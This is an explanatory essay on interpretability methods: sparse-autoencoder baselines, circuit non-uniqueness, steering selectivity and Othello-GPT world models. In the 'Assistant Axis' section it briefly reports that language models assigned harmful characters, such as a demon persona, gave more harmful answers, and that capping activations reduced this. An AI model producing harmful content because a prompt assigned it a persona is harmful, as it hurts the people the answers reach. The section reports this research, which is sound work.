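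Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each sample by adding together about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. They counted a feature as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all the true features were equally common, three kinds explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, found 99.9 per cent. They credit this fixed limit, which leaves fewer alternative ways to rebuild the data.

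In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found only 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that an autoencoder has recovered the features that generated the data. Psychologists had learned much the same about well-fitting factors from Thomson's dice.

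Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so there the researchers compared trained autoencoders with handicapped ones. They used the activations at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, and dictionaries of 73,728 directions. The handicaps were:

- **Fixed directions.** The dictionary stays at its random starting values, and training adjusts only the part that calculates the strengths.
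- **Nearly fixed directions.** Training can move each direction, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Fixed activation patterns.** The weights that calculate the strengths stay random. Training adjusts the threshold at which each feature switches on, and the directions.

One of their tests was causal editing on the RAVEL benchmark. The model reads a statement about Paris, and the researchers replace some feature strengths, chosen by a trained selector, with those for Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. The table gives averages over three BatchTopK training runs, all starting from uniformly random directions. The probing score is how accurately a single feature identifies a concept,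 such as a text's sentiment.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly fixed directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Fixed activation patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The nearly fixed autoencoder also came close on interpretability, scoring 0.87 against 0.90. For this score, one language model described each feature, and another used the description to predict which passages would activate it. TopK lost its advantage on the real activations, and its restricted versions were again competitive.

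The headline result, 0.73 against 0.72, is less striking than it sounds, because the winning directions were not really random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. In the 2,304-dimensional space used here, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in size. Training therefore had room to tilt each direction a long way towards something useful. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the maximum of 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. When the directions could not move, it was 0.56.

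An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others. The fully trained version scored 0.22 above that baseline, and the one with fixed directions only 0.06 above it. At a later layer of Gemma, and in Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a random rival that matched them was barely better than no edit. The fully trained version was significantly better in 20 of the 30 causal-editing comparisons.

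So learning does help, but a high score alone cannot show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. They also consider the reply that features may be meaningful only in groups. When they let a probe use five features at once, the fully trained versions beat the best handicapped ones by 3 to 8 per cent. They add that accepting this reply would mean losing much of the method's appeal, since researchers label and steer features one at a time.

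### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Korznikov and colleagues made the autoencoder partly random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) left the autoencoder intact and randomised the network, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one variant, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained word embeddings (the input vectors for each token) and randomised the rest. In a third, they used the models before any training. As a control, they kept the trained model but gave each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared, which destroyed any regularity in the input.

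They trained autoencoders on each variant and sampled 100 features from each. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in new passages. Its judgements were close to chance for the control. For the random networks they were about as accurate as for the trained one, at least in the larger models. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the small models, and earlier work on one-layer networks had also found that such scores differed between trained and random weights.

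A network with random weights still receives real text. Heap and colleagues suggest that it may preserve, or even amplify, the sparse structure of language, which an autoencoder can then find. In support of this, they found that features from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. They measured this with entropy, which is 0 if a feature responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, as one would expect if later features were more abstract, but stayed low in the random networks. A feature labelled "French" that responds only to "le" could therefore come from the text alone, and its label would still predict its activations.

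Interventions should do better, since a random network has no competent behaviour to change. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations while scanning it with MRI. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. Makelov and colleagues got a similar false positive when they found a direction that worked in a randomised layer.

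### Many circuits for one behaviour

Explanations of how several components work together also have rivals. A circuit is a set of some of a network's neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the outputs. Researchers usually accept a circuit if it reproduces the whole network's behaviour when run alone.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this standard selects a single circuit. They trained networks on logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits in it reproduced the function perfectly, and the neurons in any given circuit could be validly interpreted as logical steps in several ways.

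Working in the other direction, from an algorithm to the network, did not help. The researchers wrote down candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that responded to swaps as the algorithm's variables would. They found perfect matches for two different algorithms, and each matched in several places.

Some of this variety may be harmless. If a network contains two parts that can each compute the answer, it is correct to find two sufficient circuits. But a researcher who finds only one may wrongly report it as the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues also allow that an explanation may not need to be unique if we only want it to predict or control the network's behaviour. Their networks were tiny, and nobody can list every circuit in a large one, but there is no obvious reason a larger network would have fewer.

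### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Researchers who claim that a network runs a certain algorithm need a map from aspects of its activations to the algorithm's variables. They test the map by swapping a variable's value between two inputs and checking whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would. Sutter and colleagues proved that, if the map can take any form, a perfect one exists for essentially any network and any algorithm that solve the same task.

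A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. One of its layers has a different activation for each of the four cases, and the later layers turn activations B and C into "yes":

| First switch | Second switch | Activation | Answer | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | A | No | (off, off) | (same, off) |
| Off | On | B | Yes | (off, on) | (different, off) |
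| On | Off | C | Yes | (on, off) | (different, on) |
| On | On | D | No | (on, on) | (same, on) |

Algorithm 1 records whether the first switch is on, then compares that with the state of the second. Algorithm 2 computes whether the switches differ and outputs the result. Map 1 relabels each activation with the states of the two switches. Map 2 relabels it with whether the switches differ and the state of the first.

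Now run the network with both switches off, and replace the first label with its value from the case where both are on:

1. Under Map 1, (off, off) becomes (on, off). That is activation C, and the network answers "yes". Algorithm 1 also gives "yes", since the first switch is now on and the second is off.
2. Under Map 2, (same, off) stays as it is. That is activation A, and the network answers "no". Algorithm 2 also gives "no".

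Both maps pass for all 16 pairs of cases, so the same layer supports two incompatible accounts of what the network computes.

In this example every new pair of labels belongs to one of the four cases. With more inputs, a swap may produce a combination that no input has, and an unrestricted map can then assign it to some unused activation that happens to yield the answer the algorithm requires. The map can do this because it is, in effect, a lookup table. The proof makes five assumptions:

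- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- No layer gives two inputs the same activations, so none loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues show that this almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding.
- In every layer, and for every possible output, some activation leads to that output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
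- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem proves that a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. One experiment used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about John and Mary. Only the two largest models had learned to name the right recipient. Yet a flexible non-linear map could align an algorithm for the task with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. In another, much smaller network that had to compare pairs of inputs, the maps succeeded on more than 80 per cent of swaps before the network had been trained.

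These results do not discredit the linear maps that researchers normally use. Distributed alignment search, for instance, only rotates the activations before it swaps part of them. In the 410-million-parameter model, the success of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the beginning. Linear maps also match how neurons and attention heads read activations, which is through weighted sums. Later components can therefore directly use a variable that a linear map finds, whereas a flexible map may compute the variable itself.

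However, Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, which linear maps could miss. They intuitively favour linear maps but admit that they cannot justify this with a formal argument. They also found that linear maps sometimes succeeded more often than the network itself did at the task, so linear maps, too, may learn part of the task. They recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant features are linear and otherwise weighing a map's success against its complexity.

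Testing the maps on new inputs sets a more practical limit. When Sutter and colleagues tried names that had not appeared in training, the maps failed. A map that has only memorized its training examples cannot handle new ones, so a map that works on new names in new sentences is much better evidence than one that works only on familiar material.

### Rotated axes pass the same edits

Even if researchers allow only linear maps, they still have to choose the axes, and interventions can leave that choice as open as correlations did. Suppose a layer has two activations, *a1* and *a2*, which later layers use as the logits for "cat" and "dog" respectively. For one input, their values are (3, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a "both" axis, (1, 1)/√2, and a "contrast" axis, (1, −1)/√2.

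The activation extends 4/√2 along the "both" axis, so ablating that axis subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). The table gives the results of ablating and steering along each axis.

| Edit | New activation | "Cat" | "Dog" | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Ablate *a1* | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ablate *a2* | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ablate "both" | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
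| Ablate "contrast" | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Steer *a1*: add (2, 0) | (5, 1) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Steer *a2*: add (0, 2) | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Steer "both": add (1, 1) | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Steer "contrast": add (1, −1) | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

All four axes have effects under ablation and steering, so all four pass a test of whether the component is used. A researcher who measures the two words separately will find that *a1* changes only "cat" and *a2* only "dog", and will report a cat feature and a dog feature. Another may measure the sum, to see how strongly the network favours pets over other words, and the difference, to see which pet it favours. This researcher will find that the "both" axis changes only the sum and the "contrast" axis only the difference, while *a1* and *a2* each change the sum and the difference together. Each researcher can call their chosen axes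 selective, meaning that an edit changes its supposed target and nothing else.

This could easily happen in practice, because the difference is the logit difference that many patching experiments measure. A researcher who measured only this would find that ablating the "both" axis has no effect, and might conclude that the network does not use it.

More edits of the same kind will not show which axes should count as the components. If we rotate the activations and reverse the rotation in the weights that read them, the network gives the same output for every activation, edited or not. This ambiguity remains even though the researchers know exactly what each edit does, an advantage the factor analysts lacked.

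Real networks are not entirely linear, and this can break the tie. Suppose instead that the later layers pass on only positive values, so the logits are max(0, *a1*) and max(0, *a2*). Starting from the activation (0, 0), adding (1, 1) raises both logits by 1, and adding (1, −1) raises "cat" by 1 and leaves "dog" at 0. Making both edits gives (2, 0), which raises "cat" by 2 and leaves "dog" at 0, whereas the separate effects add up to 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog".

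The effects of editing *a1* and *a2*, by contrast, always add up, whether the researcher measures the two words or their sum and difference. This is a reason to prefer these axes whichever output is measured. It is only a clue, because the effects would also fail to add up for two components that the network really does combine, such as those for "Nobel" and "Peace". The test also cannot distinguish the axes if every value stays positive, because the network is then linear again.

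### Which rivals to try

The appropriate rivals depend on what the researcher claims:

| Claim | Rivals to try |
|---|---|
| This head or layer produces the behaviour. | Many random heads or layers, each with an edit that has had as much optimisation |
| This direction represents X. | Random directions, and rotated mixtures of this direction with others, at the same steering strength |
| This dictionary contains the network's features. | Dictionaries with fixed or nearly fixed random parts, and a dictionary trained on a random network |
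| The network runs this algorithm. | A different algorithm that gives the same answers, and the same kind of map fitted to a random network |
| This component is selective. | The same edits measured on other outputs, including sums and differences |

The researcher should also report the score of an edit that changes nothing, because the gap between a component and its rivals means little without that baseline. For new kinds of autoencoder, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the handicapped versions on the same data, repeating the training where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

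The number of rivals limits how strong the evidence can be. If a component is no better than a random one, it has a 1 in 100 chance of beating 99 random rivals. But this holds only if the researcher chose the component without looking at the scores used in the comparison. The best of 1,024 heads will beat 99 random ones almost every time, even if the heads' scores differ only by luck. Choosing the head on one set of prompts and comparing it with the rivals on another removes that advantage.

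## Testing whether the component is one thing or several

A component can outperform every alternative and still be several parts under one name, like Thomson's thousands of abilities. Two signs of this are that editing one component changes several concepts at once, or that editing any one of several components changes the same concept.

### The steering-effects table

A single table shows both signs. Researchers choose a list of concepts and find the component that best matches each one, then steer one component at a time and record how much every concept on the list changes. The numbers below are invented. They are changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the concept is present, so a change of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

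| Component steered | French | Past tense | Formal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French" | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "Past tense" | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| "Formal style" | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Each row gives a component's selectivity, and each column shows whether other components also move the concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, turn the two readings into scores:

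selectivity = change in the target concept / total change in the other concepts when the same component is steered

independence = change in a concept from its own component / total change in it from the other components

Decreases count the same as increases. A score of 1 means the intended effect equals all the unintended ones combined, and there is no upper limit. The "French" component has a selectivity of 4.0 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 4, while the "formal style" component scores only 2.0 / (1.8 + 0.2) = 1, because it changes French almost as much as it changes style. The independence of French is 4.0 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 2.

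Both scores depend on which concepts are on the list. A component cannot fail on a concept that nobody measured, and adding a concept can only lower its selectivity or leave it the same. Scores from different lists are therefore not comparable.

### Concepts that look separate but steer together

Mueller and colleagues used the table to test sparse autoencoder features on concepts they knew in advance. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with a chosen voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activations that 382,459 such sentences produced in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In some training sets,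 they made science and positive sentiment occur together more often than they would by chance.

Mueller and colleagues first examined the features without editing anything. Most features predicted only one concept, and a simple classifier could recover every concept almost perfectly from the features. The main flaw was that each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them before adding more made little difference. They therefore expected that steering a feature might fail to move its target but would seldom move anything else.

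For each value of each concept, they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. A probe on the model's final layer measured the change in every concept. When they scored "science", they ignored changes in "news" and "fantasy", since a sentence that becomes more scientific has to become less of something else. The table gives the average scores for three kinds of autoencoder: TopK; ReLU, the simplest kind; and the shift autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences.

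| Autoencoder | Correlation of science with positive sentiment in training | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: independence | Gemma: selectivity | Gemma: independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
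| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

None of the 24 averages reaches 1, so the unintended effects together usually outweighed the intended one. The four concepts have 11 values between them, and each score compares the effect on one value with the combined effect on seven to nine others, so a feature that moved every value equally would score only 0.11 to 0.14. At a selectivity of 0.25, the other values moved about half as much as the target on average, and at 0.84 they moved about 15 per cent as much. The features therefore favoured their targets, but most were far from selective. The best single features had selectivity as high as 1.29 and independence as high as 1.67, so at least some concepts had a fairly clean feature.

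The correlation in the training sentences does not explain the spread. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered some scores and raised others.

Interaction between the features does not explain their poor selectivity either. Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the features' highest values. The sum of the two separate effects predicted the joint effect almost exactly (R² between 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction). They call such features disjoint, and they had not expected disjoint features to be so unselective. The invented table shows how features can be both disjoint and unselective. If its effects add up, steering "French" and "formal style" at once raises French by 4.0 + 1.8 = 5.8, and 1.8 of that comes from the "formal style" component.

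In a perfectly linear network, the effects of any two directions add up, including those of the rotated mixtures in the "cat" and "dog" example. An R² near 1 therefore shows that the later layers responded almost linearly to these pushes, but it is weak evidence that the features correspond to separate parts of the network.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the spread. Setting a feature to five times its highest value puts it far outside its natural range, where side effects may be larger than usual. The tests also used simple sentences, small models and few concepts. Mueller and colleagues chose features by what activates them, and those may be the wrong features to steer.

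### Features that detect and features that control

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the features that respond to a concept in the input are mostly different from the features that put it into the output. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma models, 2,600 in the smaller and 4,200 in the larger. For each feature they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would promote if the network converted it straight into word scores. They then gave it two scores:

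- The input score is the share of the tokens activating the feature most strongly that are also on its list.
- The output score is the rise in probability of the list's leading token, adjusted for its rank, when the researchers amplify the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,").

One feature in layer 8 of the smaller model had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It responded to the word "primary", but weak steering did nothing, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a moderate strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

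Most features resembled one of these two. Detecting features were common in the first half of the network and controlling features in the last third, while features in the layers between tended to score low on both measures. A few features scored high on both, but they behaved oddly. For example, one with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses", which often follows "contact". Since both scores depend on a list of 20 tokens, they may miss features for concepts with no characteristic vocabulary, such as irony, which could explain some of the low scores in the middle layers.

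Choosing controlling features improved steering. Steered texts contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 of the listed tokens without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only the highest-scoring features. This result is nearly circular, because the researchers had selected the features for promoting those tokens. A better test is the AxBench benchmark, in which another language model judges whether a steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows its instructions. Discarding features with an output score below 0.1 raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, gains of 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their results with the lower scores that the benchmark's developers had published.

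It is therefore risky to speak of "the" feature for a concept. A researcher who identifies a feature by reading the texts that activate it will probably find one that detects the concept. If steering that feature fails, the network may still control the concept through another feature in a later layer. There may also be no single best feature to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose statistical association with a behaviour is strongest are not the best ones to steer. Features whose directions resemble the direction a probe finds for the concept tend to steer about equally well, as one would expect if the autoencoder had split one concept among them.

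The parts may also help represent other things. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, gives the example of an autoencoder that represents Einstein by combining "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Each of these is easy to understand, but removing Einstein would mean editing all three, which would damage the network's representations of other scientists, Germans and famous people.

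Goyal and colleagues suggest looking for features that matter to behaviour from the start. In artificial data with two or three known causes, a network trained only to reconstruct its input kept all the information about the causes but mixed them together. It scored between 0 and 0.51 for keeping them separate, where 1 is perfect. When they also required that changing one learned variable be enough to turn one kind of behaviour into another, the scores rose to between 0.89 and 1. However, they had built the data to satisfy this requirement, so the result does not show how often real networks satisfy it.

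The spread of effects that Mueller and colleagues found persists when features are selected better. They repeated their experiment with the features that had the greatest estimated influence on the final probe, which should favour controllers. The effects were generally much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

### One cause can have many effects

A component with poor selectivity may still be a single thing. If general intelligence exists, raising it should raise every test score, so it would score badly on selectivity despite being one factor. Likewise, editing a feature for science might change a sentence's sentiment because the network has learned that scientific writing tends to have a certain tone. Researchers need a way to distinguish one cause with many effects from several causes that their edit changes together.

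The proportional-effects test of VanderWeele and Vansteelandt is one way to check whether a component is one thing or several, because a single factor must change every indicator in proportion to its loading. They designed the test for questionnaires and do not discuss neural networks, so applying it to a steered direction extends their work.

Suppose researchers think a direction represents formality. They choose four indicators and measure them in thousands of unsteered responses. A one-factor model fits, which gives them a loading for each indicator. They then steer along two candidate directions. The numbers here are invented, and the changes are in standard deviations of the unsteered responses.

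| Indicator | Loading | Direction A: change | Change / loading | Direction B: change | Change / loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids contractions | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Avoids slang | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Uses polite phrases | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Uses long words | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The changes add up to 1.15 for both directions, so you could not tell them apart from a total formality score alone. Direction A behaves as a single factor should, but no single change in formality could produce direction B's effects, which are 0.5, 0.2, 1.2 and 0.08 after scaling. Direction B looks more like a direction for politeness that also removes contractions.

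A failure has other possible explanations. An indicator may have reached its limit, as when a text already has no contractions to lose. Steering too strongly may also damage the text in ways unrelated to formality. Researchers should therefore steer within the natural range and generate enough responses to distinguish real departures from sampling error.

Passing the test is weaker evidence, for the same reason that a broad treatment could not expose Thomson's model. Direction A might be the sum of two features, one that changes contractions and slang by 0.40 and 0.30 and another that changes polite phrases and long words by 0.25 and 0.20. The two features would pass the test when steered together but fail it when steered separately. Steering harder along direction A would not reveal the two features either, because in a network that responds as linearly as those of Mueller and colleagues,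 doubling the strength roughly doubles every effect and leaves the proportions unchanged.

The next step is to split the direction and steer with each part, but this requires a rule for which parts count. Any direction *d* is the sum of d/2 + w and d/2 − w, where *w* can be any other direction. If *w* affects slang, the two parts will affect slang differently even if *d* is a single factor. A fair split uses parts that vary separately on ordinary inputs, such as two features that are often active in different texts. If no such parts exist, or if they all produce effects in the same proportions, the case for one factor is much stronger.

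### Pushing the assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study of the characters that chatbots play, comes close to what a factor analyst with access to the brain might have done. The researchers had three language models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with 1,200 responses per role. They averaged each role's activations over the responses that another model judged to express the role, then looked for the principal components of these averages.

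The leading component was similar in all three models. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end, and fanciful characters such as bards and ghosts were at the other. The models' default assistant character was near the extreme of the reviewer end, but it fell in the middle of the other main components. Lu and colleagues interpret the leading component as a measure of how much the model is behaving as its usual assistant.

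This component covers only part of the variance between roles. It took 4 components to cover 70 per cent of that variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The leading component is the largest, so it must cover at least 17.5 per cent in Gemma, 8.75 per cent in Qwen and 3.68 per cent in Llama. These shares also depend on the list of roles, which the researchers developed with the help of another language model. The leading factor in a set of mental tests likewise depends on which tests the set contains.

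For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues steered along a different direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. It is the difference between the average default activation and the average activation for the roles. Its cosine similarity to the leading component was above 0.71 at the middle layer, so the two directions could be up to 45 degrees apart. Steering along the component itself worked equally well, so the experiments do not show which of the two directions, if either, the models use.

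Pushing the models along the axis changed several things:

- **Identity.** Away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be the character they were playing. Qwen often invented a human past, Gemma preferred non-human identities, and Llama did both about equally.
- **Style.** Pushed further, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose, and Qwen sometimes did too.
- **Harmful answers.** Towards the assistant end, the models gave significantly fewer harmful answers when a prompt had assigned them a harmful character.
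- **Self-description.** The researchers also steered two models that had not yet received any training as assistants. Towards the assistant end, both described themselves as friendlier and more helpful. Gemma also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama became less open and curious.

In Qwen and Llama, Lu and colleagues kept activations from falling below a typical assistant value on the axis. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They had tried many combinations of layers and limits and chosen the one that best balanced safety and performance, so other settings might lower performance.

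It is much less clear whether the axis is one thing. A single factor could have all these effects, but it should have them in fixed proportions. Here, weak steering mainly changed identity, while strong steering changed style. The axis may combine several parts, or the strong steering may only have moved the activations outside their normal range.

A separate experiment by Lu and colleagues gives a better reason for doubt. They assigned the models a role, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all the roles, position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, so it accounted for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variance. As with total cholesterol, the same value can have different consequences depending on what produced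 it.

Researchers could go further with the proportional-effects test. They would measure identity, style, harmfulness and self-description in unsteered responses, estimate a loading for each, and check whether gentle steering changes them in proportion to those loadings. They could then repeat the comparison, moving the model along the axis with prompts instead. If steering and prompting changed the four measures in different proportions, then even if the axis separates consultant personas from ghost personas well, at least one of the two methods must also affect the measures through something other than the axis.

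## Testing whether a component's name fits what it does

A component can behave as a single thing and still have the wrong name, because several names may fit the same evidence. An edit with the expected effect therefore supports a name only if other plausible names would have led researchers to expect a different one.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of brain research on a machine that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502, a 1975 computer chip with 3,510 transistors. They simulated the chip as it loaded three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study animals with damage to one part of the brain. The table combines their counts with two from the magazine Communications of the ACM.

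| Games that failed to load | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

Jonas and Kording found well over a hundred transistors that were each necessary for one game but not for the other two. It would be "grossly misleading", they write, to call one of these "the Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and none is specialised for a game.

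Suppose a transistor matters only when the chip adds 1 and 1 in a certain column and has to carry a digit. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that does this sum while loading, only Donkey Kong will fail to load without the transistor. The names "Donkey Kong transistor" and "carrying transistor" then fit all three results equally well, however many times the test is repeated on Donkey Kong. To choose between them, we can remove the transistor and load a fourth program that does the same sum, which should load if the first name is right and fail if the second is.

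Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from their lesions if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, since each game depends on many. Researchers face a similar problem when ablating a feature makes a language model worse at French but not at German or Spanish. The feature might represent French, or something that the French test happened to require, such as accented letters.

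In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between chips and brains misleading. Brains, for example, have spare circuits that compensate for damage, and they change as they learn. Researchers can read and edit every part of a neural network, as they can with a chip, but networks also learn and often compensate for damage, as brains do. Compensation makes lesions harder to interpret, so it is no reason to trust component names more.

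### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over any opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its first choice of next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. It had not simply memorised games, because when they removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 per cent.

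To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. Non-linear probes got 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25 per cent on a network with random weights, so training had made the state of the squares easier to decode from the activations.

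They then tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and repeated this at each later layer. If the network used the information, it should then predict the moves that would be legal with the changed disc, and it usually did. On 1,000 test positions, the unedited network averaged 2.72 errors against the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. After the edit, the average was 0.12.

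In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). This gave a simpler description than black and white, which the network had seemed to represent in some complicated non-linear form.

| How the probe classifies squares | Type of probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
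|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | Non-linear | 98.7% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | Linear | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why a linear probe can read "mine" but not "black". Let *m* be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign, and white when they differ. Suppose that a linear probe calculates

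w_1 m + w_2 t + b

and should give a positive number for black and a negative one for white. A disc is black when *m* and *t* are both +1 or both −1, and the probe's two scores for these cases add up to 2b. The scores for the two cases in which the disc is white also add up to 2b. The same number would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights can work. A non-linear probe has no such limit.

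The 75 per cent is also consistent with this account. About 53 per cent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would score about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 per cent.

### Edits that worked under a worse description

Nanda and colleagues also steered the network by adding a direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the activations at every layer. The average number of errors was 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, against 0.12 for the older method, and 0.02 when they removed a disc, against 0.11. Both methods worked, so a researcher who had seen only the older one work would have had no reason to look for a better description.

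The edits could not distinguish the descriptions because, at any one moment in a game, they amount to the same change. If it is Black's turn, turning a black disc white also turns one of "my" discs into one of "theirs", and the same moves become legal. But the descriptions differ about what one fixed direction will do on different turns:

| If the direction means | Adding it on Black's turn makes the disc | Adding it on White's turn makes the disc |
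|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Black |
| Mine | Black | White |

Li and colleagues' method could not show this difference because it calculated a new change to suit each position. Nanda and colleagues used the same direction for "mine" whichever player was about to move. They also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves, and others that attended only to the opponent's, which makes more sense if the network tracks "mine" and "theirs" than if it tracks colours.

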